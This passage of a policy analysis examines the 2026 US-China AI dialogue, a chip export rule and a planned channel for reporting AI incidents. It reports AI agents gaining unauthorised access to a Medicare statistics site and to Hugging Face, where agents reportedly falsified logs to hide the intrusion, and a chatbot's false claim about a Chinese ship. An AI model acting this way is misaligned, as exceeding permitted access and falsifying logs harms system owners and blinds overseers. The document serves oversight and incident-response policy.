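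The trade channel also brings AI closer to the dispute over chips. Kimmel, the former diplomat, wanted to leave export controls to the economic channels so that they would not take over the AI talks. The AI talks are now in an economic channel themselves, so his advice no longer keeps the two subjects apart. An American official in Geneva could say that chips were someone else's responsibility, but Bessent would have trouble saying so, particularly after November.

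### Two texts from one summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the AI agreement late on the last night of the visit, and Xinhua, China's official news agency, published its own the next day. The table compares the American text, as described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

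| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A "dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

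The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report does not use the term. Bessent had told reporters on 20 September that the talks would be called the "US-China AI dialogue", so the American name changed within a week.

The difference in names probably matters little for now, because the two texts otherwise describe nearly the same thing. It could matter later if the governments argue about scope. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a dialogue on superintelligence would be much narrower than one on AI. American officials use the term for all AI, but a Chinese negotiator who wanted to keep an awkward subject off the agenda could cite the researchers' narrower meaning.

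Neither text commits the governments to decide anything. Both are also broad enough for China to reopen the argument about chips. It could say that access to advanced chips is one of the benefits of AI, much as it left room for chips on its agenda for Geneva. Neither text mentions testing, non-state actors or human control, the aims Bessent has described in public.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

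### What Bessent wants from the talks

Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries differ.

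At the same dinner, Ambassador Xie called for more cooperation on trade and technology and said that the future was bright but the road had twists and turns. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), which covers both speeches, reports no reply from him to Bessent's AI proposals.

Between May and November, then, Bessent named three main aims besides the incident channel, and each has its own difficulty.

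His first aim in May was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Both governments fear what such actors could do with them, and Xiao has also written about attackers who gain new abilities in hacking and biology. But many of China's leading models are open source, and a company that lets anyone download a model cannot keep it from criminals. A strict rule would therefore demand far more of the companies behind those models than of OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to models they keep on their own computers. Cai had this kind of demand in mind when she warned that security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, among other things. The governments might still agree to test open models for dangerous abilities before release. That would burden China less, though it would not help with models people have already downloaded.

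The second aim, exchanging testing practice, needs technical staff the most. Xiao and Cai both proposed something similar in May, so it has support among Chinese experts. But the Americans suspect Chinese companies of copying their models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the May summit, Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

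The dispute over copying affects even an exchange that involves no access to models. If American testers explained how they get a model to reveal its most dangerous knowledge, Chinese testers could use the method to check their own models, but somebody trying to copy an American model could also use it to extract better answers. The officials who investigate copying would want to review anything CAISI planned to share, and they would have good reason to say no. The offer also looks less than sincere to China, since Washington is proposing to compare safety methods with people it accuses of theft.

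Human control is the easiest aim to endorse. Xi has repeatedly said that AI should stay under human control, and Bessent later announced an understanding that covers military operations. But no published text from the dialogue defines human control, and without a definition it is the aim that requires the least of either government.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Six days after Bessent's speech, and three days before Trump and Xi met again, the Commerce Department released new restrictions on AI chips. The department already limited sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. But a Chinese company could rent such chips from a data centre in another country, and the legality of this was much less clear. Commerce had advised that selling computing power as a service did not fall under export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

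The new rule targets the renting of computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The same applies to companies elsewhere that have a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure for comparing chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

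For example, a data centre in Japan could rent 500 of these chips to a Chinese company, because they total only 8 million units. If a linked data centre rented the same company another 500, the total would reach 16 million, and anyone supplying either site with more chips for this purpose would need a licence. The department counts linked sites together to stop companies from avoiding the rule by splitting their orders.

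The rule also covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that a data centre that starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years ago. Centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get one. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because Washington thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American companies in those five countries are exempt if they report every month.

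The department said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Bessent had openly differed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played this down. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over spying allegations that China's foreign ministry called groundless, which made it politically risky to appear lenient on chips.

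As a result, the department that leads the AI dialogue also directed the restrictions that China most resents. This could help the talks. If China wants a concession on chips, He is at least talking to someone with influence over chip restrictions, which was not clearly true of the Americans in Geneva. But it also gives Beijing a reason to make cooperation on AI safety depend on chip concessions. Such linkage is much easier when the same two people handle both issues.

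Beijing's visible response was limited to trade, and it did not publicly threaten the AI dialogue. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Later in November it extended the suspension of its restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January. Beijing therefore kept the option of again restricting minerals that American manufacturers need. Using minerals rather than the AI dialogue as leverage makes sense, because losing gallium would hurt Washington far more than losing a meeting about AI.

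Restrictions continued after the summit. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that the United States had put South-East Asian companies, including the Nvidia customer Megaspeed, on its export blacklist. One of the companies had links to the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

### What happened in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour, and Trump and Xi then had an unplanned lunch. The chip rule was due to take effect the same day. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had both helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump.

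The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for the wider relationship. Xi said that disagreements "should be managed constructively", which the newspaper took as a reference to the chip rule. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China had good reason to stay close to Trump, because divisions within his administration were driving the restrictions and he could keep them from getting worse. If she is right, China may care more about Trump's goodwill than about his Treasury secretary's proposals on testing.

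The clearest American statement about AI came the next day in a CNBC interview, where Bessent described the understanding on military operations and insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition". But he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported. He was therefore offering to compare safety tests with a country whose models he considered part of the threat. That position is coherent, since governments also negotiate with countries whose missiles they fear, but it limits what American testers will be allowed to say.

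Neither government wants the dialogue to slow AI development. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi. Xi called for cooperation on safety, which is different from a slowdown. When Guo announced the dialogue in May, he said the two countries should promote AI's development as well as its governance. China's main complaint about the chip controls is that they hold its companies back. Bessent said in September that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which left the decision to the companies.

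This rules out much of what a safety agreement might contain, including limits on training or a joint pause after a serious incident. It leaves measures that barely slow development, such as comparing tests and sending warnings. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that a system for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful model. He is right that incident reporting leaves this gap, but a compulsory test would delay release, and a failed test would delay it further, so his proposal would meet the same objection unless both governments decided the delay was worthwhile.

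### The round reported for 27 November

Both governments had promised another AI meeting around November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that the two sides had formally confirmed a round for 27 November, and that their teams had been settling the agenda and the participants in person and online. The article cited no source for the date and did not say who would attend.

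There is no known public record that this round took place, or of who attended and what they agreed if it did. In a commentary published three days before the supposed date, Abiri still said only that the next dialogue was due in November, which is a little surprising if both governments had formally confirmed the date.

The two governments may have met quietly, or postponed the round because of the chip rule or the new blacklist. The newspaper may also have been wrong. Or Washington may count the Shenzhen summit as the promised meeting. Bessent had said in September that the next AI talks would take place there, and in his November speech he said the summit would advance the dialogue. But an hour-long summit between presidents would be a poor substitute for a working session, because the presidents would not compare methods for testing models.

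The trade side of the channel was easier to follow that month. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the results the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). Officials from both countries discussed farm product regulation and access to each other's markets, and agreed to keep working through the group.

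## The planned channel for reporting AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government's published summary adds much detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published the day before Asia-Pacific leaders gathered in Shenzhen, still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of his promised guardrails after the summit.

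Bessent's descriptions of the channel have changed. On 20 September he proposed notification of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The text published days later covers "incidents" of any kind. By November, according to EconoTimes, he was describing a way for each government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. These versions would cover different incidents. If criminals stole an American model, that might threaten national security long before it caused any harm. A Chinese model deleting a hospital's records would be a serious incident but not necessarily a threat to national security.

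Beijing has not published its own version, but 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to Chinese state television. People on the Chinese side of the talks told the account that time had been short in September, so the governments had left the specifics for November. According to the commentary, they still had to settle which events to report, how fast to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report.

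A penalty for failing to report an incident could cause trouble. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, is the most detailed public proposal, and it recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. Washington would probably insist on that too. Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he would see such a penalty as a step in that direction.

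### Who would have to pass on a warning

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese computer system during a test. Someone has to notice, and the company has to tell the US government. Officials then have to work out how serious the incident is, a senior official has to decide to notify China, and an office has to send the message. When Beijing asks what the agent did, a specialist has to be available to answer. The table shows who could do each job in each country, based on what the agencies do now.

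| Step | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, or the owner of the affected system | The same, or CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | A way to see how people use models they have downloaded |
| Company report | CAISI, under voluntary agreements | The internet regulator | A clear national duty to report what a model has done |
| Government assessment | CAISI; the NSA for hacking; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | The regulator and CNCERT, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory | An agreed judge of severity |
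| Decision to notify | Bessent, the Super Intelligence Force or the president | Probably the party leadership | A named official who can decide at short notice |
| Transmission | Treasury or State Department | Commerce ministry, foreign ministry or the regulator | A named office on each side |
| Technical reply | CAISI | The regulator's technical staff or a laboratory | Specialists who know each other |

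The second step depends on domestic law. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has part of such a system at state level. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days, but diplomacy with China is the federal government's responsibility.

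China's internet regulator issued rules in 2025 that give network operators a few hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The rules suit companies that have been hacked, but it is less clear that they would cover a company whose own model had hacked someone else, particularly abroad. Chinese officials still have a domestic reason to want such reports, because China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

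Elmgren and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start work on the channel anyway, because the risks are growing quickly and the negotiations will take time. That is sensible as long as neither government treats a lack of reports as proof that there have been no incidents. If the US government reports nothing to China, there may have been no incident, or nobody may have told US officials about it.

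Downloadable models are a problem that reporting laws cannot easily fix. OpenAI can search its records of what its agents did, but a Chinese company that has released a model for anyone to copy has no such records and may learn of an incident from the news. Bessent's phrase about each government's own models is also hard to apply to these models. If a gang in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack an American bank, it is not obvious that China should report the attack, or that it could.

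For the later steps, Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff. In Washington, the State Department would lead, with support from CAISI. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the internet regulator, which could pass a notice to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. They proposed this before the governments gave the AI talks to trade officials. Bessent and He could still hand the channel over to these agencies, but if they keep it, they will need people on call at all hours who can tell a model malfunction from a cyberattack.

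### What should trigger an alert

Experts have proposed three main triggers for a report. Triolo proposes reporting cases where an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly.

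The triggers would catch different events. In this table, assume each time that the system affected is in the other country.

| Event | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Nuclear command or critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads non-public files on a statistics website | Yes | No | No |
| Hundreds of agents break into a software platform | Yes | Depends on the damage | Perhaps |
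| An agent shuts down a hospital by mistake | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| A military's AI reports missiles that do not exist | No | Only if somebody acts on it | Yes |

The unauthorised access trigger is the easiest to apply, because a company can usually establish that its agent accessed something without permission before anyone has estimated the damage. Its drawback is the number of reports it could generate. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a British research organisation that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August, including 306 in July. Most were presumably minor, and the count is worldwide. But if the two governments reported every case like these, they would exchange about ten messages a day at July's rate, and staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

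A very high threshold has the opposite problem. The channel might go unused for two years, and in a real emergency the duty officer would be sending a first message to a stranger. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, each with its own procedures, and regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the staff in practice. The proposed triggers would fit this scheme fairly well. Minor unauthorised access could go into a periodic written summary, serious harm could require an immediate notice, and anything involving nuclear command could go straight to the leaders' offices.

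Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident is narrower than Triolo's. It covers only a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. An agent that quietly reads a few government files would also not count, even if it showed that the developer had lost track of its system.

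Who sets the threshold also matters. Wang Zhiyuan writes that China wants equal treatment and worries that the United States will decide alone what counts as a serious threat. This is commentary, not an official statement, but in May Cai Cuihong made a similar complaint about American testing standards. The governments could avoid some of this argument by agreeing on a list of example incidents instead of a general definition.

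### Telling an accident from an attack

Sisson divides AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better because no government would report its own attack. Elmgren and Koh would also exclude incidents that are clearly the work of a hostile state. Attacks by criminals or terrorists could still be reported through it, because neither government ordered them and both may want to stop them.

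An intrusion may look the same to its target whoever caused it. A Chinese engineer who finds an American AI agent inside a power company's network can see what it is doing but not whether anyone told it to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in November, doubts that either government yet knows how to assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

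Even the developer may not know what happened. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A company could therefore give its government a wrong account in good faith, and the government could pass it on to China. An early notice should separate what the sender has confirmed from what it only suspects, and allow for later corrections.

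A government can also claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, and state hackers might find a rogue AI agent a convenient excuse. The claim is more believable if the sender makes it before the victim notices the intrusion, because a real attacker would be giving up the advantage of surprise. It is also more believable if the sender provides enough detail for the victim to block the agent and the intrusion then stops. None of this proves innocence, but it gives the other side a reason to investigate before retaliating.

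Investigating an incident takes longer than sending an alert, so Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose consultations after each incident as well as notification procedures. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. The consultations would include company representatives and technical officials, the people most likely to know why an agent did what it did.

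Military accidents may need a different channel. In a scenario published by Lawfare, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military urgently needs to tell China that the system's behaviour is unintended. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News. They have not explained which channel would handle such an incident. If civilian officials and the military each expect the other to send the warning, it could arrive late even if both channels work.

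### The Medicare case, if the website had been Chinese

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

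Most of that time passed before OpenAI knew. The company took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on which day in August it learned, and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the planned channel had already existed, the channel's speed would have made almost no difference, assuming OpenAI had taken just as long to tell Washington. Beijing would have received the report on 10 September if American officials had assessed and forwarded it within an hour, or on 12 September if they had needed two days to set up a call.

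A message that late could not have stopped anything, but it could have helped the ministry check which files the agent had read and assured Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered the access. But two days earlier, three American agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Chinese officials might well have wondered why the Americans were admitting that week to an intrusion from June, and what else they had not mentioned.

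A reporting deadline for companies would still leave a long delay when a company is slow to discover an incident. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of discovery, and the government had taken one more day to notify China, the warning would still have arrived between 48 and 78 days after the access. For the warning to arrive much earlier, OpenAI would have had to notice the access sooner, which depends on how closely it monitors its agents.

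The channel might have been more useful in the other direction. Suppose the Chinese ministry had spotted the intrusion on 20 June and asked Washington about it. OpenAI did not yet know, so American officials might have replied honestly that they knew of no such incident. In September that answer would have looked like a lie. They would have done better to reply that no company had reported anything and that the government had asked them all to check. If the question had included the exact time of the intrusion and technical traces, OpenAI could have searched its records in June instead of discovering it in August.

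Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models. He has not publicly described a way for a government to ask about incidents involving another country's models, or a deadline for answering such questions. Both seem worth adding, since the affected government will sometimes learn of an incident first.

Discovering the Medicare access earlier could also have helped people with no connection to the website. The access came before the Hugging Face hack in July. If OpenAI had known in June that one of its agents had entered a real government system during an exercise, it might have tightened its controls, and a notice from Washington could have prompted Chinese developers to check their own exercises. But the incident probably would not have qualified for a notice. It meets Triolo's test of unauthorised access, but the harm was too small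 to meet Chan's definition or Elmgren and Koh's.

### Two older communication links

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Permanent staff at each end exchanged written notices in fixed formats, such as advance warnings of missile tests, so that a test launch would not surprise anyone. The centers handled this routine business alongside the existing hotline between the two countries' leaders.

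The fixed formats left duty officers little to write and reduced the risk of translation errors. More importantly, the governments had already agreed which events required a notice, so nobody had to decide whether to send one when tensions were high. With a voluntary AI channel, someone would have to make that decision each time, probably while dealing with other problems.

Elmgren and Koh suggest copying the staffing of the American centre, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy, though the deputy in an AI version could come from CAISI. They also want a standard notification form, which the governments could base on existing systems for classifying AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A short form might have fields for when the incident began, what system it affected, whether it was still going on,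 whether the sender had intended it, and what the receiver could do to limit the damage.

AI incidents are harder to cover in such a system than missile tests. A government plans a missile test in advance, and the other side can watch for the launch and compare it with the notice. AI accidents are unplanned, and if Washington failed to report one, Beijing might never find out. Each side would therefore have fewer chances to learn whether the other was keeping its word.

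The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries has no fixed formats or steady traffic. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call requires 48 hours' notice. China left the line dormant during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and refused a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. It did not formally suspend the line either time. Elmgren and Koh add that American calls on the separate Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

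In all four cases, Beijing showed its anger at something the United States had done by declining to talk. It could easily do the same after an AI incident. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital, for example, Chinese leaders might be too angry to take a call about it. This is a reason to use written notices, which can reach the right engineer even if no senior official is willing to answer. It is also a reason to use civilian offices, which Elmgren and Koh think are somewhat less likely than military ones to be cut off in a political dispute.

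China's record does not show that it rejects all private communication. An expert named Zhao, interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), says that when Beijing genuinely fears escalation, it usually prefers direct, private contact with the other government and turns to intermediaries if it has no direct line. If Zhao is right, China would be more likely to use the AI channel for an accident that frightened it than for one that mainly embarrassed Washington.

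### Reasons to stay silent

A company that reports an accident may face investigations, lawsuits and worried customers. If it says nothing, there is a fair chance that nobody will find out. Its government has similar reasons not to tell a rival government.

A case from the spring of 2026 shows how strong those reasons can be. In Wang Zhiyuan's account of a CNN report, American military analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it falsely reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the chatbot's claim. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Wang suggests that the episode led to the incident channel, because the talks in New York took place two days after CNN published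 its report. The dates alone are poor evidence, and Elmgren and Koh were already recommending a channel after the May summit.

None of the three triggers clearly covers the ship incident, because no agent broke into anything, nobody was hurt, and no nuclear command system was involved. Yet the mistake could have led to a clash between the two countries. To report it, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that its forces used chatbots for this work and had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

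Reports can also reveal what a country's models can do. If Washington admits that an agent got into a well-defended Chinese network, it tells Beijing that an American company has a model that can do this. The admission also points to a weakness in the network that the Chinese may not want the Americans to study further. Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because the United States was ahead. A Chinese official could be equally reluctant to report that a Chinese model had escaped control, since Bessent has called Chinese models dangerous and could cite the incident as a new example.

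The governments can limit these risks by leaving methods out of the first notice. The receiving government needs to know which system to check and how to stop the damage, but usually does not need the model's name or the instructions it was following. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges of this kind. Triolo thinks that the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, and that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

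The two governments could also promise not to use a notice as grounds for punishment. That would be awkward for the Treasury, which administers American financial sanctions. A Chinese company would have good reason not to report an accident if the report might reach the Treasury, which is another reason to put the American end of the channel elsewhere.

False alarms are a smaller problem here than in nuclear early warning, because the recipient has to check a computer system, not decide whether to launch missiles. But if a hospital disconnects its network every time a warning arrives, patients may suffer for nothing, and after several mistaken alerts the staff may ignore a real one. A government could also send a false warning on purpose to see how the other side responds. The sender should therefore have to state on the form how confident it is, and withdraw any notice that turns out to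 be wrong. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary argues that neither country can learn how these risks develop without a record of cases, so even a withdrawn notice has some value.

The two sides could practise on incidents that are already public. American officials could fill in a draft form for the Medicare or Hugging Face case, and Chinese officials could say what they would have needed to know and when. Experts who spoke to VOA before the November talks thought even an exchange about recent incidents would be a good sign. China would have to bring a case of its own, and the Americans would learn something from its choice about what Beijing is prepared to report.

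## Competing explanations of why talks stall

The US and Chinese governments could practise on old incidents in an afternoon with a few specialists and a draft form, but neither has announced that it has tried. People who have studied or joined US-China talks disagree about why even steps this small are so hard. Some blame weak institutions, while others blame the race for AI supremacy, different ideas of what AI governance means, or the habit of making talks on one subject depend on another. Their advice differs too, because a government has good reason to hire more testers if it blames its institutions but little reason if it blames the race.

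### Institutions that cannot follow through

Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition are fundamental, but argues that weak bureaucratic capacity explains why talks can fail even when both leaders want them to succeed. It draws on Paul Triolo, who stresses how many agencies have a stake in frontier models and how much their mandates overlap.

If this explanation is right, talks should stall after the leaders endorse them, when somebody has to test a model, choose a threshold or give an order. They should suffer most when a new American president replaces the senior officials. They should go better where each side has a technical body that can work with the other's, as the American and British institutes did. A channel that collapsed despite having capable people on both sides would be evidence against the explanation, as would a new institution that made no difference.

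The events of September 2026 fit this explanation poorly. According to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, American officials wanted a joint working group whose members had both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, and hoped for a separate round of AI talks before Xi reached Washington. Asia Society recommends something very similar. After many delays, the governments fitted AI into the trade talks instead, and their summaries of the summit's AI agreement mentioned no such group. American officials had clearly thought of including experts, so the obstacle was either Beijing's reluctance or Washington's other priorities.

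Seth Center, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, told the same newspaper that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not work for a subject as new and fluid as AI. A delegate with a script may know the subject well and still need permission from above to respond to an unexpected offer, so training would not fix the problem.

### A race that neither side wants to lose

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributes the failures to China's motives. In a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States and argued that Beijing worried more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. He thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control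 as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

Other American participants give similar accounts. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that four people who attended the Geneva meeting recalled the Chinese side dismissing runaway AI as almost theoretical and turning to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

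The race also makes Washington reluctant to talk. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that American leaders do see AI as risky but put competition first when they think about China.

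If this explanation is right, the two governments should agree only to measures that require no sacrifice from either. McGuire also expects China to accept real limits only once it believes it cannot catch up and fears what American models could do to it. He would be wrong if China accepted a limit that held back its own models while it was still close behind, or refused to bargain even after the gap had grown very large.

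Mistrust alone cannot explain why talks sometimes happen and sometimes don't, because it hardly changes. The two governments distrusted each other when they met in Geneva, when they failed to meet again, when their presidents agreed on a sentence in Lima and when they restarted the talks in 2026. McGuire's version of the explanation is better because it depends on the size of the gap, which does change.

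Events in the spring of 2026 partly tested McGuire's explanation. In April Anthropic announced its Mythos model and withheld it from the public. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". A month later Beijing announced a new AI dialogue. The sequence seems to fit McGuire's mechanism, but he also writes that China had long wanted a dialogue. Washington was the government that changed its mind, which a theory about Beijing's incentives cannot explain. Sullivan said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks and found little interest until Mythos appeared.

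There is also some evidence that a smaller gap makes talks easier. An adviser to China's government told Hindustan Times that Beijing may no longer need to tie AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April. But Beijing could agree to talk without a concession and still refuse to accept limits, so McGuire could be right about limits even if the adviser is right.

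### Two meanings of "AI governance"

Karman Lucero, writing for Project Syndicate after the Geneva meeting, attributes the difficulty to domestic law. American regulators mostly deal with particular harms in particular industries, such as unsafe medical products. The Constitution also limits what the federal government can do. Lucero cites two 2024 Supreme Court cases, *Murthy v. Missouri* and *Moody v. NetChoice*, which support the view that computer code, including content-moderation algorithms, can count as protected speech. The government has much broader authority over military AI and, arguably, over chip exports. American negotiators therefore come to the talks with a list of security dangers and an interest in voluntary standards.

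China's only strict national AI rules at the time came from the internet regulator and dealt mainly with content. Models had to follow "socialist values" and the Communist Party's positions on sensitive subjects. Lucero writes that party leaders regard international AI talks as too important to leave to engineers or company heads, which helps explain why they treated Geneva as part of the wider relationship.

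If Lucero is right, friendlier relations and better staff would not be enough, because the delegations would still have different goals. Agreement should be easiest where both governments control the technology, and the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons fits this prediction well. The theory would look weaker if the two countries' rules became more alike but the talks did not improve.

Chinese and American AI rules have become somewhat more alike. China's 2025 risk framework covers loss of control and biological weapons, and Trump's June 2026 order set up classified tests of how well models can hack. Neither visibly changed what happened in New York that September. Lucero also noted in 2024 that China, like the United States, regulates many uses of AI sector by sector and takes advice from outside experts, so the two legal systems may always have differed less than the delegations did.

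The United States and China fear different things about AI, which may matter more than the difference in law. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, argues that Americans fear AI systems that improve themselves until people lose control. Chinese companies have less computing power and think such systems are a long way off. Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party.

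The two sides can also hide such differences behind a shared word. Kimmel warns that "controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. For example, an American might call a model controllable if its developer can shut it down. A Chinese official who remembers how foreigners lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 might see an American company's power to do that as the problem. Both could still sign a statement in favour of controllable AI.

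### Talks as payment or punishment

Governments link AI safety talks to other issues in two ways. A government can demand concessions before it will talk, as China has often done by asking the United States to ease chip controls first. It can also stop talking to punish the other side for something unrelated. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal, but rejecting such deals does not prevent a government from suspending talks as punishment.

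If talks stall because a government suspends them as punishment, they should stop within days of an event that the government publicly cites, however good the staff are, and restart once it has made its point. Talks that continued after a serious provocation, or lapsed without one, would count against this explanation.

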